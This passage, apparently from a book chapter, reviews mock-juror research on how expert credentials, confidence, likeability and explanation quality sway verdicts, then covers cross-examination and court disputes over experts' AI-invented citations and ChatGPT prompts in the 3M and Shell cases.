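The theory has two similar versions, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. In both, a listener can examine whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, which psychologists call central or systematic processing. She can also take a shortcut, such as assuming that professors are usually right about their own subject, which is called peripheral or heuristic processing. *Individual versus group decision making* explains that Chaiken's model allows people to do both at once, while the elaboration likelihood model treats them more as alternatives.

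People examine an argument only if they have both the motivation and the ability. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes an experiment on each. Petty and colleagues gave people a message in favor of comprehensive exams for college seniors, supposedly written by either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. Listeners whom the exams would not affect were much more persuaded when the message was attributed to the commission. Those with a personal stake ignored the author and responded to the quality of the arguments. Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied ability by making a message easy or hard to understand, and found that people relied on the apparent expertise of its source when it was hard.

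Most jurors are probably motivated to evaluate the testimony carefully, since their verdict matters to somebody. So the theory predicts that credentials will sway them mainly when the testimony is too hard to follow.

A courtroom differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken the effect. The experiments used a high-school class as a source with little expertise, whereas opposing experts in court usually have fairly similar credentials. In one experiment, the psychologist Alice Eagly made a message hard to understand by shuffling its sentences, but even bad expert testimony normally makes sense to somebody.

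A "peripheral" cue is separate from the argument, but it can still be useful. Judges, for example, tell jurors to consider an expert's credentials.

### Credentials in a trial about PCBs

Cooper and colleagues tested the prediction with a one-hour video of an invented trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, the chemicals in Joiner's case, had given him cancer. The company admitted he had been exposed, so the only question was whether the PCBs had caused his cancer. One professor testified for each side.

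The researchers varied the credentials and language of the plaintiff's expert. In one version he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In the other he had studied at obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and published much less. He testified either in plain language, saying that PCBs caused liver disease in rats and mice, or in jargon, using words like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology checked that the plain and technical testimony contained the same information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and always used jargon.

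Fifty-four adults from the Princeton area each watched one of the four versions and gave a verdict without discussing it. They also estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer.

| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
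| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the expert who used jargon but not the expert who spoke plainly. This is the classic evidence that jurors rely on credentials when they cannot follow the testimony, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

The paper gives a p-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but only 12 people watched one version and 16 the other. The counts that best fit the percentages are 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The probability estimates are better evidence because they use more information than a yes-or-no verdict. They are still limited, because the researchers assigned whole viewing groups to a version and there were only 19 groups.

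The theory also doesn't explain all the results in the table. For the expert with strong credentials, jargon raised the average estimate from 53% to 96%, which is hard to explain if jargon only keeps people from following the argument. The researchers speculate that people expect a famous scientist to sound difficult and feel let down by one who doesn't. Participants also answered about seven out of ten questions about the testimony correctly, with no clear difference between the versions, so the jargon did not stop them from remembering the facts.

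The video contained no cross-examination, which in a real trial gives the lawyer a chance to make the expert translate.

### What a fee tells jurors

In 2000 Cooper and another colleague, I. M. Neuhaus, examined experts who testify often and earn a lot for it. Mock jurors took such witnesses to be biased, which Cooper and Neuhaus called the "hired gun" effect. *Individual versus group decision making* suggests that mock jurors who hear complex testimony rely more on how much and how often an expert is paid, and are worse at noticing flaws in the evidence.

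People also say they distrust paid experts. In a survey of 488 adults by Marcus Boccaccini and Stanley Brodsky, respondents found experts most believable if they came from the same community, treated patients, had testified for both the prosecution and the defense, and took no payment for testifying.

Having testified for both sides is the most useful item on that list, because it shows at least that an expert's conclusions vary from case to case. Having testified for only one side is weaker evidence that her opinions are for sale. Suppose an honest toxicologist thinks that a certain solvent is dangerous. Only plaintiffs' lawyers will call her, so after ten years she will have testified forty times for plaintiffs and never for a manufacturer, without ever having changed an opinion for money.

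### An examiner's experience or a tested method

Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks, N. J. Schweitzer and Dawn McQuiston used forensic evidence to compare the witness and the method more directly in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016). They varied whether scientists had tested the technique, whether the examiner had a lot of experience, and whether the technology was simple or sophisticated.

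In an online experiment, people read a summary of about 700 words describing either a sexual assault case with a bite mark or an attempted murder case with a fingerprint. They thought the match was stronger evidence if scientists had tested the technique, but the testing did not affect how guilty they thought the defendant was. The examiner's experience affected both judgments.

The researchers then filmed the fingerprint case from a script of about 7,500 words and had groups of jurors and jury-eligible adults deliberate on it. The examiner's experience still made the fingerprint seem like stronger evidence, but whether anybody had tested the method no longer made a difference. Deliberation changed the verdicts of nearly one juror in five, almost always from guilty to not guilty, but it had little effect on what jurors thought of the evidence.

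This is the best evidence that jurors prefer an impressive witness to a sound method, because the more realistic of the two experiments gave the more worrying result. The technology made no difference in either experiment, which counts against the idea that anything that looks scientific sways jurors.

The researchers suspect that people believe fingerprint comparison works when the right person does it. If so, jurors would learn little from hearing that someone had tested the method. But hearing that no one had tested it should have surprised them, and it apparently didn't.

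The result is less alarming for two reasons. The researchers changed several aspects of the examiner's background at once, so it is unclear whether jurors responded to training, the number of cases or appearances in court. The examiner's experience also may not have changed the outcome. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes filmed jury simulations that Schweitzer ran with federal funding. Experience again influenced jurors more than validation of the method did, but it didn't seem to affect whether they convicted.

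Experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly, and forensic science seems to be no exception, according to the researchers quoted in Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*. People improve with practice when they find out whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does every day. A fingerprint examiner who declares a match usually learns only that the jury convicted, and it may have done so because of her testimony. Twenty years of this could make her faster and more confident without making her more accurate. Her results on a test with known answers, even one taken in her second year on the job, would be much better evidence of her accuracy than her years of experience.

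### How sure the expert sounds

The lawyers and judges whom Anthony Champagne and colleagues surveyed in 1991 preferred experts who were highly confident and reached definite conclusions. Lawyers who choose such experts may be making a small mistake.

For *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (2009), Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster filmed three versions of an expert testifying that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In the low-confidence version, his voice trembled, he corrected himself and he asked the lawyer to repeat questions. In the medium version, he spoke steadily and called himself "reasonably certain". In the high version, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was certain. The researchers had ratings from 299 students after excluding those who would never impose the death penalty.

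The students rated the calm witness the most credible, the forceful one slightly lower and the nervous one far lower. The version they saw accounts for about a third of the variation in their ratings of the witness's trustworthiness (calculated from the published test statistic), and most of that comes from the gap between the nervous witness and the other two.

The difference between the calm and the forceful witness is harder to interpret because the students did not rate the forceful one as significantly more confident. They found him less likeable and trustworthy, so they may have disliked his bluster rather than his certainty. The students were partly reasonable in marking down the nervous witness, since a psychologist who keeps losing his thread may not know his subject, though he may also just be in court for the first time.

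Admitting that a method can fail can help or hurt an expert, depending on the method. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, Martin and Moore report, jurors valued bite-mark evidence less after the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors, but found fingerprint evidence more credible after the same concession. Schweitzer suggests that jurors already trusted fingerprints more. If so, whether jurors take a concession as a sign of honesty or of a weak method may depend on how much they already trust the method.

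An expert's confidence is good evidence only if she is more confident when she is more likely to be right. If an examiner says "certain" in cases where she is right 99% of the time and "probably" in cases where she is right 80% of the time, her choice of words is very useful to a juror. It is useless if she says "certain" every time, and jurors who hear her only once cannot tell which kind of examiner she is. The FBI's hair examiners overstated what their method could support in nearly all of the trials the FBI reviewed.

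### Unpleasant experts

Likeability also affects how jurors rate an expert, though it has even less to do with being right. When Brodsky and colleagues showed mock jurors a psychologist who was either friendly or cold, the jurors found the friendly one more credible and trustworthy. But the friendly psychologist also made more modest claims, which are often better science, so the jurors who preferred him may have been right.

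In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) varied an expert's quality and likeability separately. The expert predicted that a murderer would be violent again. The high-quality expert had a doctorate from Yale, 14 years of specialist experience and a measured accuracy of 90–94%, and had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours using a validated method. The low-quality expert was a psychotherapist with no training in assessing violence, who had met the murderer for 30 minutes and altered the method to suit personal judgment. Each expert was either pleasant or arrogant. Across two studies, 456 people rated how persuasive the expert was from 0 to 100.

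| | High-quality expert | Low-quality expert |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, pleasant | 84.5 | 62.7 |
| Study 1, arrogant | 72.8 | 47.9 |
| Study 2, neutral | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Study 2, pleasant | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Study 2, arrogant | 69.1 | 53.2 |

Arrogance lowered an expert's score by about 12 points in each study, whatever the quality of the evidence. Pleasant experts did no better than neutral ones, so people seem to assume that an expert is decent until they see otherwise. That comparison is imperfect because the neutral version was a transcript, while the other experts in the second study appeared on video. In the second study, an arrogant expert with good evidence did barely better than a pleasant one with poor evidence.

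Quality still mattered more than likeability in both studies, but this does not show that participants could judge a method. The researchers changed everything at once, including the degree, the track record, the independence and the interviews, so anyone could tell from the credentials alone which expert was better. The result fits Goldman more than it refutes Brewer. People can make decent use of a measured track record described in plain words, together with information about bias and about whether other experts agree, but real jurors often hear none of this.

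Neither quality nor likeability significantly changed how many people chose the death penalty. The likeability result is reassuring, but quality should have mattered, because the expert's prediction was the main information they had.

Seeming knowledgeable doesn't always help either. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) reports an experiment in which 136 students watched a five-minute video of a real expert witness who showed either more or less knowledge, including better or worse credentials. The students noticed the difference, but they did not trust or agree with the more knowledgeable expert more than the less knowledgeable one, and they liked her less.

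### Explanations that satisfy

Besides the witness and the evidence, jurors may be judging how good the explanation feels, whether or not it is correct. This is called explanation satisfaction. A juror knows whether an explanation satisfies her even when she has no way of knowing whether the expert is right.

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors. Participants read a story, based on a real case, about a highway patrol officer accused of murdering a student in the 1980s. An expert testified that touch DNA (the tiny amount people leave on things they handle) from the student's car door belonged to the officer.

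The researchers varied several cues about the expert, who had either a PhD or only a bachelor's degree in molecular biology. In the first two experiments, the expert had either processed the DNA or supervised the laboratory. In the last two, the expert was either a man or a woman.

A PhD made the expert seem slightly more expert in all three experiments, but it never significantly affected verdicts. In the first experiment, but not the second, people voted guilty more often when the expert had handled the DNA. The expert's gender had no effect on verdicts. The first experiment also included an outside expert whom one side had hired to review the report. People responded to him much as they did to the other experts with a PhD. This doesn't contradict the hired gun effect, because people read nothing about him earning a large fee or having a long career of testifying.

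Gittings and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often changed several features at once, such as prestige, age and experience, while their own study changed only the degree. This may explain why credentials mattered in the PCB trial but not in the DNA case. Another possible reason is that two professors contradicted each other in the PCB trial, so jurors needed some way to choose between them, while nobody contradicted the expert in the DNA case.

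### Does satisfaction cause verdicts?

Satisfaction with the explanation predicted guilty verdicts in all three experiments. The odds ratios were 1.88, 1.53 and 1.44, which means that each extra point on the seven-point satisfaction scale went with an increase in the odds of a guilty vote of 88%, 53% and 44%. For a juror who would otherwise have an even chance of voting guilty, one more point raises the chance to

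1.88 / (1 + 1.88) = 65%

in the first experiment, and to about 60% in the other two. This is a substantial association, though smaller than the paper's remark that such a juror was almost twice as likely to vote guilty.

It is also only a correlation, and the order of the questions makes it hard to interpret. Participants gave their verdict before rating the explanation, so those who had just voted to convict had a reason to think well of the evidence for conviction. Careful readers might also have both understood the explanation better and found the rest of the case convincing.

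In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the testimony to test whether satisfaction has an effect of its own. In the rewritten version, the expert gave the same conclusion and reasons at about the same length, but in a more casual, hesitant and muddled way, often saying "like". The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one version or the other.

The muddled version lowered satisfaction from 6.06 to 5.67 out of 7 and made the witness seem less expert, but it did not significantly change the share of guilty verdicts.

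The paper does report an indirect effect on verdicts, which is the product of two estimates. The clear version raised perceived expertise by 0.35 points. Each point of perceived expertise went with an increase of 0.32 in the logarithm of the odds of a guilty vote. The indirect effect is

0.35 × 0.32 = 0.11,

which raises the odds by about 12% and would move a juror from a 50% chance of voting guilty to 53%. Random assignment supports only the 0.35. The 0.32 is another correlation, and it has the same problem as before, because jurors who have decided to convict may think more highly of the expert who helped to convince them.

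The experiment could not have detected such a small effect on verdicts directly. About 370 people read each version, and with groups of that size, the difference in guilty votes commonly shifts by three or four percentage points by chance alone. Finding no effect on verdicts is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Both versions were also fairly satisfying, so a really bad explanation might do much more damage.

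The researchers never varied whether the science was sound. Every participant read about the same DNA, procedure and conclusion, so the experiments can't show whether jurors would prefer a satisfying explanation of a bad study to a clumsy explanation of a good one. They also can't show whether a satisfying explanation is a useful guide to the quality of the evidence. It would be if experts with better evidence generally found it easier to explain clearly, which seems plausible for honest scientists. But it would stop being useful if lawyers picked the expert who explains best, as the paper advises, and then looked for a conclusion that suits the client.

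### The judge's approval

A witness also gains some credibility just by appearing in court. *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), a blog post on the research, describes the gatekeeper effect as jurors giving scientific evidence extra weight because a judge has vetted it. Schweitzer and Saks tested this with undergraduates in *The Gatekeeper Effect*. They varied the quality of the evidence, the credibility of the expert, and whether the evidence appeared as part of a trial. Participants were more easily persuaded when it did, and the researchers concluded that a judge who admits poor evidence gives it credibility it doesn't deserve.

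At trial, a witness also testifies under oath, and a listener may assume that somebody would have objected to nonsense. The comparison with ordinary life therefore does not show how much of the extra trust comes from the judge.

Trusting the judge would be quite sensible if judges screened well. In the invented example of 100 experts, 60 of them sound, the good judge admitted 54 sound experts and 8 unsound ones, so 87% of the experts the jury heard were sound. A juror who knew only that this judge had admitted an expert should become considerably more confident in her. If the judge drew names at random, 60% of the admitted experts would be sound on average, and the juror would have no reason to become more confident. The Florida judges were closer to the random judge, because they were about as likely to admit a flawed study as a sound one.

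Jurors can also count a credential twice, once on its own and once through the judge's decision to admit the expert. If a judge admits a toxicologist mainly because she is a professor, the ruling gives jurors little reason to trust her beyond the professorship itself.

### How far jurors prefer the witness to the method

The table compares some of these cues by how much of the variation in ratings each explains. A figure of 2%, for example, means that which version people read explains 2% of the differences between their ratings. The figures are only a rough guide because they depend on how extreme the researchers made each contrast.

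| Difference between versions | What people rated | Share of variation | Effect on verdict or sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD or bachelor's degree (Gittings and colleagues) | Expertise | 1–2% | None detected |
| Clear or muddled wording (Gittings and colleagues) | Expertise | 3% | None detected directly |
| Pleasant, neutral or arrogant (Younan and Martire) | Persuasiveness | 7% | None detected |
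| High or low overall quality (Younan and Martire) | Persuasiveness | 13–19% | None detected |
| Nervous, calm or forceful (Cramer and colleagues) | Trustworthiness | about 33% | Not compared |

Jurors sometimes favor credentials and confidence over method, but not as a general rule. A degree on its own has very little effect, and people trust an expert who sounds absolutely certain slightly less than one who sounds reasonably certain. Jurors are most likely to favor credentials and confidence when the testimony is hard to follow, when the experts contradict each other, or when they already assume that the method works and only question the examiner's competence. They probably make that assumption about a lot of forensic evidence. In most of the experiments, cues such as credentials and confidence changed people's opinion of the expert much more than their verdict, but so did flaws in a study.

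Whether a juror should rely on a cue depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. A relevant degree is a useful cue only when the other witness lacks one. Charm is almost never reliable, and neither is experience if the expert never learned which of her answers were wrong. A measured track record is clearly reliable enough to use, and people appear willing to use one when told about it.

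Jurors who don't need a cue such as an expert's credentials can still use it to persuade others. In *Individual versus group decision making*, groups of mock jurors deliberated on a case in which one expert relied on strong research and the other on weak research. When jurors who favored the better research talked more about the experts' credentials, their group was more likely to reach the verdict that research supported. Someone who could not follow an argument about an experiment could still follow one about who was better qualified. The same tactic would presumably work just as well for a juror who favored the weaker research.

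## What cross-examination can expose

The opposing lawyer may still help a juror who misses a confound or trusts an examiner because she sounds sure. The Supreme Court counted on this in *Daubert*, calling vigorous cross-examination one of the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". The questioning may take only an hour or two, but its success depends largely on what the lawyer has learned in the months before.

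### From the report to the witness stand

Opposing lawyers get their first material for cross-examination from the expert's written report. In federal civil cases, the report must list her testimony from the previous four years and her publications from the previous ten, so the lawyers can look up what she said before. They may find that an epidemiologist who now relies on a study of 80 workers told another court three years ago that 80 workers were too few.

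According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), a law firm's guide to the federal disclosure rule, amendments in 2010 protected drafts of the expert's report, and most messages between the expert and the lawyers who hired her, from disclosure to the opposing lawyers. The drafting committee had found that the earlier, more open rule raised costs and led lawyers and experts to hide such communication. But the expert must still disclose the "facts or data" she considered, and courts commonly take that to include material she read and decided not to use.

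The deposition comes next. The opposing lawyer normally gets one day of up to seven hours to question the expert without a jury present. She can therefore safely ask open questions, such as why the expert left out a Danish study. If the expert answers well, she knows to avoid the topic at trial. If the expert answers badly and then gives a different answer at trial, she can read the earlier one aloud from the transcript. Criminal defense lawyers rarely get to depose experts, so they may first hear the analyst's explanation at the same time as the jury.

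At trial, the lawyer switches to yes-or-no questions. These may cover the expert's bias (how much she has earned from this client), basis (which medical records she never read), method (whether anybody has tested it) or contradictions with her earlier statements. Questions about basis can bring out facts that jurors would otherwise never hear, because the federal rules let an expert state an opinion without first giving the facts behind it. The lawyer who called the expert can then question her again to try to repair the damage.

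Jurors need no training to understand an expert's fee or a contradiction, so a lawyer with limited time has good reason to concentrate on those. But a well-paid expert can be right, and so can one who has changed her mind. Questions about method bear more directly on whether the opinion is correct, but a lawyer will find those exchanges much harder to win.

### What has to go right

A question about method helps the jurors only if the lawyer finds the flaw, the expert fails to explain it away, and the jurors see why it matters. Suppose that each step succeeds 60% of the time when the one before it has succeeded. Jurors would then discount

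0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22%

of the flawed opinions. If the lawyer hired a scientist who found 95% of the flaws, the figure would rise only to 34%, because the expert would be just as hard to pin down and the jurors would find the flaw just as hard to understand.

The expert knows the subject far better than the lawyer does, so she can easily answer without admitting a weakness in her study. Suppose the researcher is testifying about the version of the floor cleaner study in which the people who breathed the fumes sat in a basement and the others sat upstairs. "The people who breathed the fumes were in a basement, weren't they?" the lawyer asks. "They were," she says, "and we made sure that both rooms had the same temperature and the same chairs." "So the basement could have caused the headaches?" the lawyer asks. "One can always imagine other explanations," she replies. "But I've studied indoor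 air for twenty years, and our result is what the chemistry of this cleaner would lead you to expect."

The lawyer's question was sound, but the answer does not fix the flaw. The rooms still differed in light, air and view. Everyone who breathed the fumes was in the basement, so twenty years of experience cannot separate the effects of the fumes from those of the basement. Yet the answer is polite, detailed and possibly all true, and a juror who had not already worked out the problem might well think the researcher had dealt with it.

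The lawyer would have done better to ask whether anybody sat in the basement without the cleaner. The researcher would have to say no. The lawyer could then ask how many headaches such people would have had, and she could honestly answer only that nobody knows. Because these questions are about facts of the study rather than her opinion of it, she has less room to evade them. But only a lawyer who already understands confounds is likely to think of them.

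### Cross-examination in mock trials

To find out whether cross-examination helps, researchers need to show mock jurors a sound study as well as a flawed one. Suppose jurors rate both studies 5 out of 7 when nobody questions the expert, and hostile questions lower both ratings to 4. Jurors have then become more suspicious of experts in general, which is a skepticism effect, but an experiment that used only the flawed study would make the questioning look successful. Courts want sensitization, meaning that jurors trust the flawed study less and the sound one at least as much as before.

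Kovera summarizes several such experiments in her article for the Association for Psychological Science. In 1999 she, McAuliff and Hebert varied the construct validity of an expert's research, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A scientifically informed cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to the difference. In 2019 Chorn and Kovera got a similar result with the inconsistent intelligence test they had also shown to judges and attorneys. But in 2015 Austin and Kovera found that cross-examination helped jurors when the expert's study lacked a control group and the questions explained the problem.

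The successful experiment probably differed from the other two in how much the jurors already knew. Most American adults know what a control group is for, so the lawyer mainly has to prompt them to ask what the result is being compared with. Far fewer know what makes a psychological test consistent, so the lawyer would have to teach them. Cross-examination is a poor way to teach, because the lawyer may only ask questions and the witness has no wish to help. An opposing expert can at least explain the flaw in her own words.

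If this is right, cross-examination works best on the flaw that jurors are most likely to notice on their own, as they did in McAuliff's experiments.

These three results can't settle the question, though, because the experiments did not all use the same expert evidence or the same questions. The lawyer in the 2015 experiment may have asked better questions. A stronger test would show jurors the same case, with equally clear questions about several different flaws.

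### Whether lawyers find the flaw

The researchers wrote the cross-examinations in these experiments, so the mock lawyers already knew what was wrong with the study, whereas real lawyers have to find the flaws themselves. In the 2002 experiment in which 95% of attorneys said they would move to exclude the expert, Kovera and her colleagues also asked the attorneys how they would cross-examine the expert. The attorneys rarely mentioned problems with internal validity, which is whether a study's design supports its claim about cause and effect. They questioned the internal validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

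The attorneys' inability to tell the studies apart seems worse than their silence. Jurors learn as little from an attack by a lawyer who can't tell them apart as a judge learns from a routine motion to exclude, and to the extent that the attack persuades jurors, it makes them skeptical. An honest expert may even suffer more than a dishonest one, because a lawyer can always ask whether she is absolutely certain, and a careful scientist will say no.

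Lawyers do not seem to learn these skills in law school. As Kovera notes, psychologists had already found that advanced law students were much worse than advanced graduate students in psychology at evaluating statistical claims and research methods. A lawyer who can't pay a scientist to write the questions may therefore leave even basic errors unchallenged, as defense lawyers usually did in the trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied.

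### Invented citations

A lawyer needs no scientific training to look up a citation, and this check has become surprisingly productive now that experts use AI systems. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the state opposed a preliminary injunction with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the declaration cited articles that do not exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. The court still denied the injunction.

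Judges have treated such errors in different ways. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a law firm's article, describes a declaration for the AI company Anthropic in which the false citation linked to a real article. The court struck only the paragraph containing the citation, but said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. The article also covers *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a dispute over Medicare and Medicaid charges, in which an expert used ChatGPT to generate his report and did not check it. The plaintiff who hired him learned this only at the deposition.

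Damien Charlotin, a law teacher, has compiled a database of more than 1,300 known cases since 2023 in which people used material invented by AI systems in US legal proceedings, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. A false citation is a good reason to check the rest of a report, but it doesn't show that the expert's opinion is wrong. A report whose citations are all accurate may still rely on a worthless study.

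### The prompts in the 3M case

An expert's AI chat history can reveal more than his citations. In January 2020, gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing three people and damaging hundreds of buildings. Residents sued 3M, which had serviced the factory's gas detectors. A few weeks before a trial in 2026, 3M hired an engineer who had never testified as an expert to give an opinion on whether its technicians had met the standard of care.

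The engineer had used ChatGPT for his report. The title of Koebler (2026), *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, quotes the engineer's prompts, which are among the court records. According to Blaze Media's *'Expert witness' humiliated in $61 million lawsuit* (2026), he wrote in his first prompt that he needed to show that 3M had met the standard of care "and why". The resulting draft put 3M's responsibility at 0%.

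The account of how the prompts were disclosed comes largely from the plaintiffs' lawyers. One of them, Will Moye, gives his version in Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). The plaintiffs received 14,000 pages the day before the deposition, and Moye used another AI system, Claude, to scan them. They included a five-page "Citation Overlay" that listed the draft report's sources and looked like ChatGPT output. During the deposition, the engineer produced about 350 pages of chats without a court order.

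The plaintiffs' lawyers also claim that ChatGPT wrote most of the report, and have variously put its share at more than 80% and at 90%. Under questioning, the engineer first denied that AI had written his report, then said it had helped with "formatting and everything else". His lawyer told CBS News that the engineer had reviewed thousands of pages and had not left his opinions to ChatGPT. 3M says he reached his own conclusions first.

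Lawyers often suspect that an expert started from the conclusion, but they can rarely prove it. If the engineer had asked a junior colleague in person to show that 3M was blameless, there would have been no transcript. The prompts gave the plaintiffs his instructions in his own words, and jurors could understand them without knowing anything about gas detectors.

The instructions also affect the report's value as evidence. An AI system told to show that 3M is 0% at fault will probably write much the same report whether or not 3M was at fault, so by Goldman's ratio the report should barely change a reader's opinion. The engineer replied at trial that he "had an opinion already". That may be true, since the chats don't record what he had read on his own. But then any support for his opinion has to come from that earlier reading and not from the report.

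After the deposition, 3M dropped him from its witness list, and the plaintiffs called him instead. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 people, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from Arnold & Itkin, a firm that represented them. 3M disputes the verdict and plans to appeal.

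One of the plaintiffs' lawyers believes that the engineer's testimony influenced the result, but the earlier trials give reason for doubt, because plaintiffs could evidently win without the chats. The National Law Review's *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025) reports that in November 2025 another jury awarded $118.7 million in damages from the same explosion. The Moye Law Firm puts 3M's share of the blame in that verdict at 49%. The plaintiffs and the evidence were different, so 3M's lower share in 2026 does not mean that the chats backfired. Their clearest effect was that 3M gave up its own witness before any juror had to evaluate him.

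### Prompts as part of the method

Using AI does not by itself disqualify an expert. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that a federal court in New York allowed an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm his view of an alternative product design. Judges also do not accept mere suspicion that an expert used AI. Apple argued that an opposing expert must have used it because her corrected report contained more em dashes, but the judge found the evidence "unimpressive", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck.

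*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* includes a dispute over AI that selected what an expert read. The foundation, an environmental group, claims that a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, lacks proper protection against floods and storms. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert. Mondaq's *Magistrate Judge Orders Production Of AI Prompts Used By Expert Witness* describes how her research assistant ran the companies' documents through GPT-4o on a private server to find the relevant ones. Shell wanted to see the prompts.

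An invented example shows why the assistant's search requests could matter. Suppose that 1,000 of the documents discuss rising seas, half of them with alarm and half dismissively. If the assistant asks for documents about rising seas, the system might return all 1,000. If he instead asks for documents in which the company recognizes the danger, it might return 450 of the alarmed ones and 50 of the dismissive ones. A historian who reads the second set with perfect care will find that nine documents in ten took the danger seriously, when the true share is half. A cross-examiner could not discover this from her report, and the historian might not know it herself. No court has found that anything like this happened to Oreskes.

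On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts or state formally that none existed. He reasoned that an expert's method is "fair ground for discovery" and that filtering the documents was part of the method, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026). The two sides had agreed not to demand each other's expert notes and drafts, but he did not think the agreement clearly covered prompts. The foundation also said its expert had used only search terms, which it had already handed over. Farrish doubted this because the expert's assistant had mentioned "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

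The foundation objected, and in June the district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order while he considered the objection. On November 20 he upheld the order and gave the foundation until December 18, 2026, to comply, according to Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026). The archive is a campaigner's website and the article was partly written by ChatGPT, so it would be a weak source on its own. But Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), from a company that sells legal research tools, also reports that a district judge held that such prompts were part of the basis for an expert's opinions. It adds that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. Shell may therefore win the dispute and still be unable to reconstruct the search.

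Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in a note on Mondaq, called the precedent for the May order thin and warned that parties could start demanding every discarded query. That could be a real burden, since people often try dozens of prompts before settling on one. But they also compared prompts to the criteria for selecting a dataset, which courts have long let the other side examine. The comparison seems strong when a prompt decides which documents an expert sees, but it is much weaker when a prompt asks for help with a clumsy sentence.

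Some parties are already settling the question by agreement. In *Air-Evac EMS v. Aetna*, another case in the same federal district, an agreed order from November 2026 protects prompts, outputs and logs, including those from experts' work. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) notes that experts must still make the disclosures the federal rules require, and that the judge can order further disclosure for good cause.

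The Shell and 3M disputes also give experts a reason to keep fewer records, much as the rules before 2010 led experts and lawyers to avoid putting their conversations in writing. Saved prompts give the other side material for cross-examination, while an expert who deletes them may have only a vague memory to disclose. Courts could reduce this incentive by requiring experts to save any prompt that selects or analyzes evidence and letting a missing record count against the opinion.

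## What an opposing expert adds

A lawyer who suspects that the floor cleaner study is worthless can only question the researcher who ran it, but the company that makes the cleaner can also hire its own air scientist. The scientist would probably notice the basement when she read the researcher's report. At trial she could explain to the jurors why a windowless room might give people headaches, so the lawyer wouldn't have to get the researcher to admit it. She could also offer a different conclusion, for instance that the fumes she measured were too weak to affect anybody.

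An opposing expert may also change how the other side's witness behaves. *Considering Forensic Science* (Scobie, 2018) quotes the economist Roger Koppl and a co-author, who compare an unopposed expert to a wizard and think opposition makes experts act more like teachers. If they are right, opposition helps jurors learn from experts instead of deferring to them.

The jury never sees some of the air scientist's work. She can draft the lawyer's deposition questions and supply the reasons for a motion to exclude. Most experiments on opposing experts have tested only their testimony, so they may understate how much hiring one helps.

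### Doubt in the right place

Like cross-examination, an opposing expert can produce either sensitization or just skepticism. To tell which, researchers need four groups of mock jurors. Each group reads about either a sound or a flawed study, with or without an opposing expert. These invented ratings, from 1 to 7, show two possible results.

| | No opposing expert | Opposing expert: skepticism effect | Opposing expert: sensitization |
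|---|---|---|---|
| Sound study | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Flawed study | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The opposing expert's contribution is the change in the bottom row:

gain in sensitivity = (sound − flawed, with the expert) − (sound − flawed, without).

It is zero under the skepticism effect and 1.8 under sensitization.

Small gains in sensitivity are easy to miss. With four groups of equal size, the estimate of the gain is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the average fall in ratings. An experiment that shows jurors became more suspicious can therefore be too small to show whether they also became slightly more discerning.

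The distinction comes from research on psychologists who testify about why eyewitnesses make mistakes. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 such studies from before 1995. In 10 of them, the psychologist's testimony made jurors more skeptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors had become better at telling good eyewitness conditions from bad, and only two found that they had.

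### Levett and Kovera's experiments

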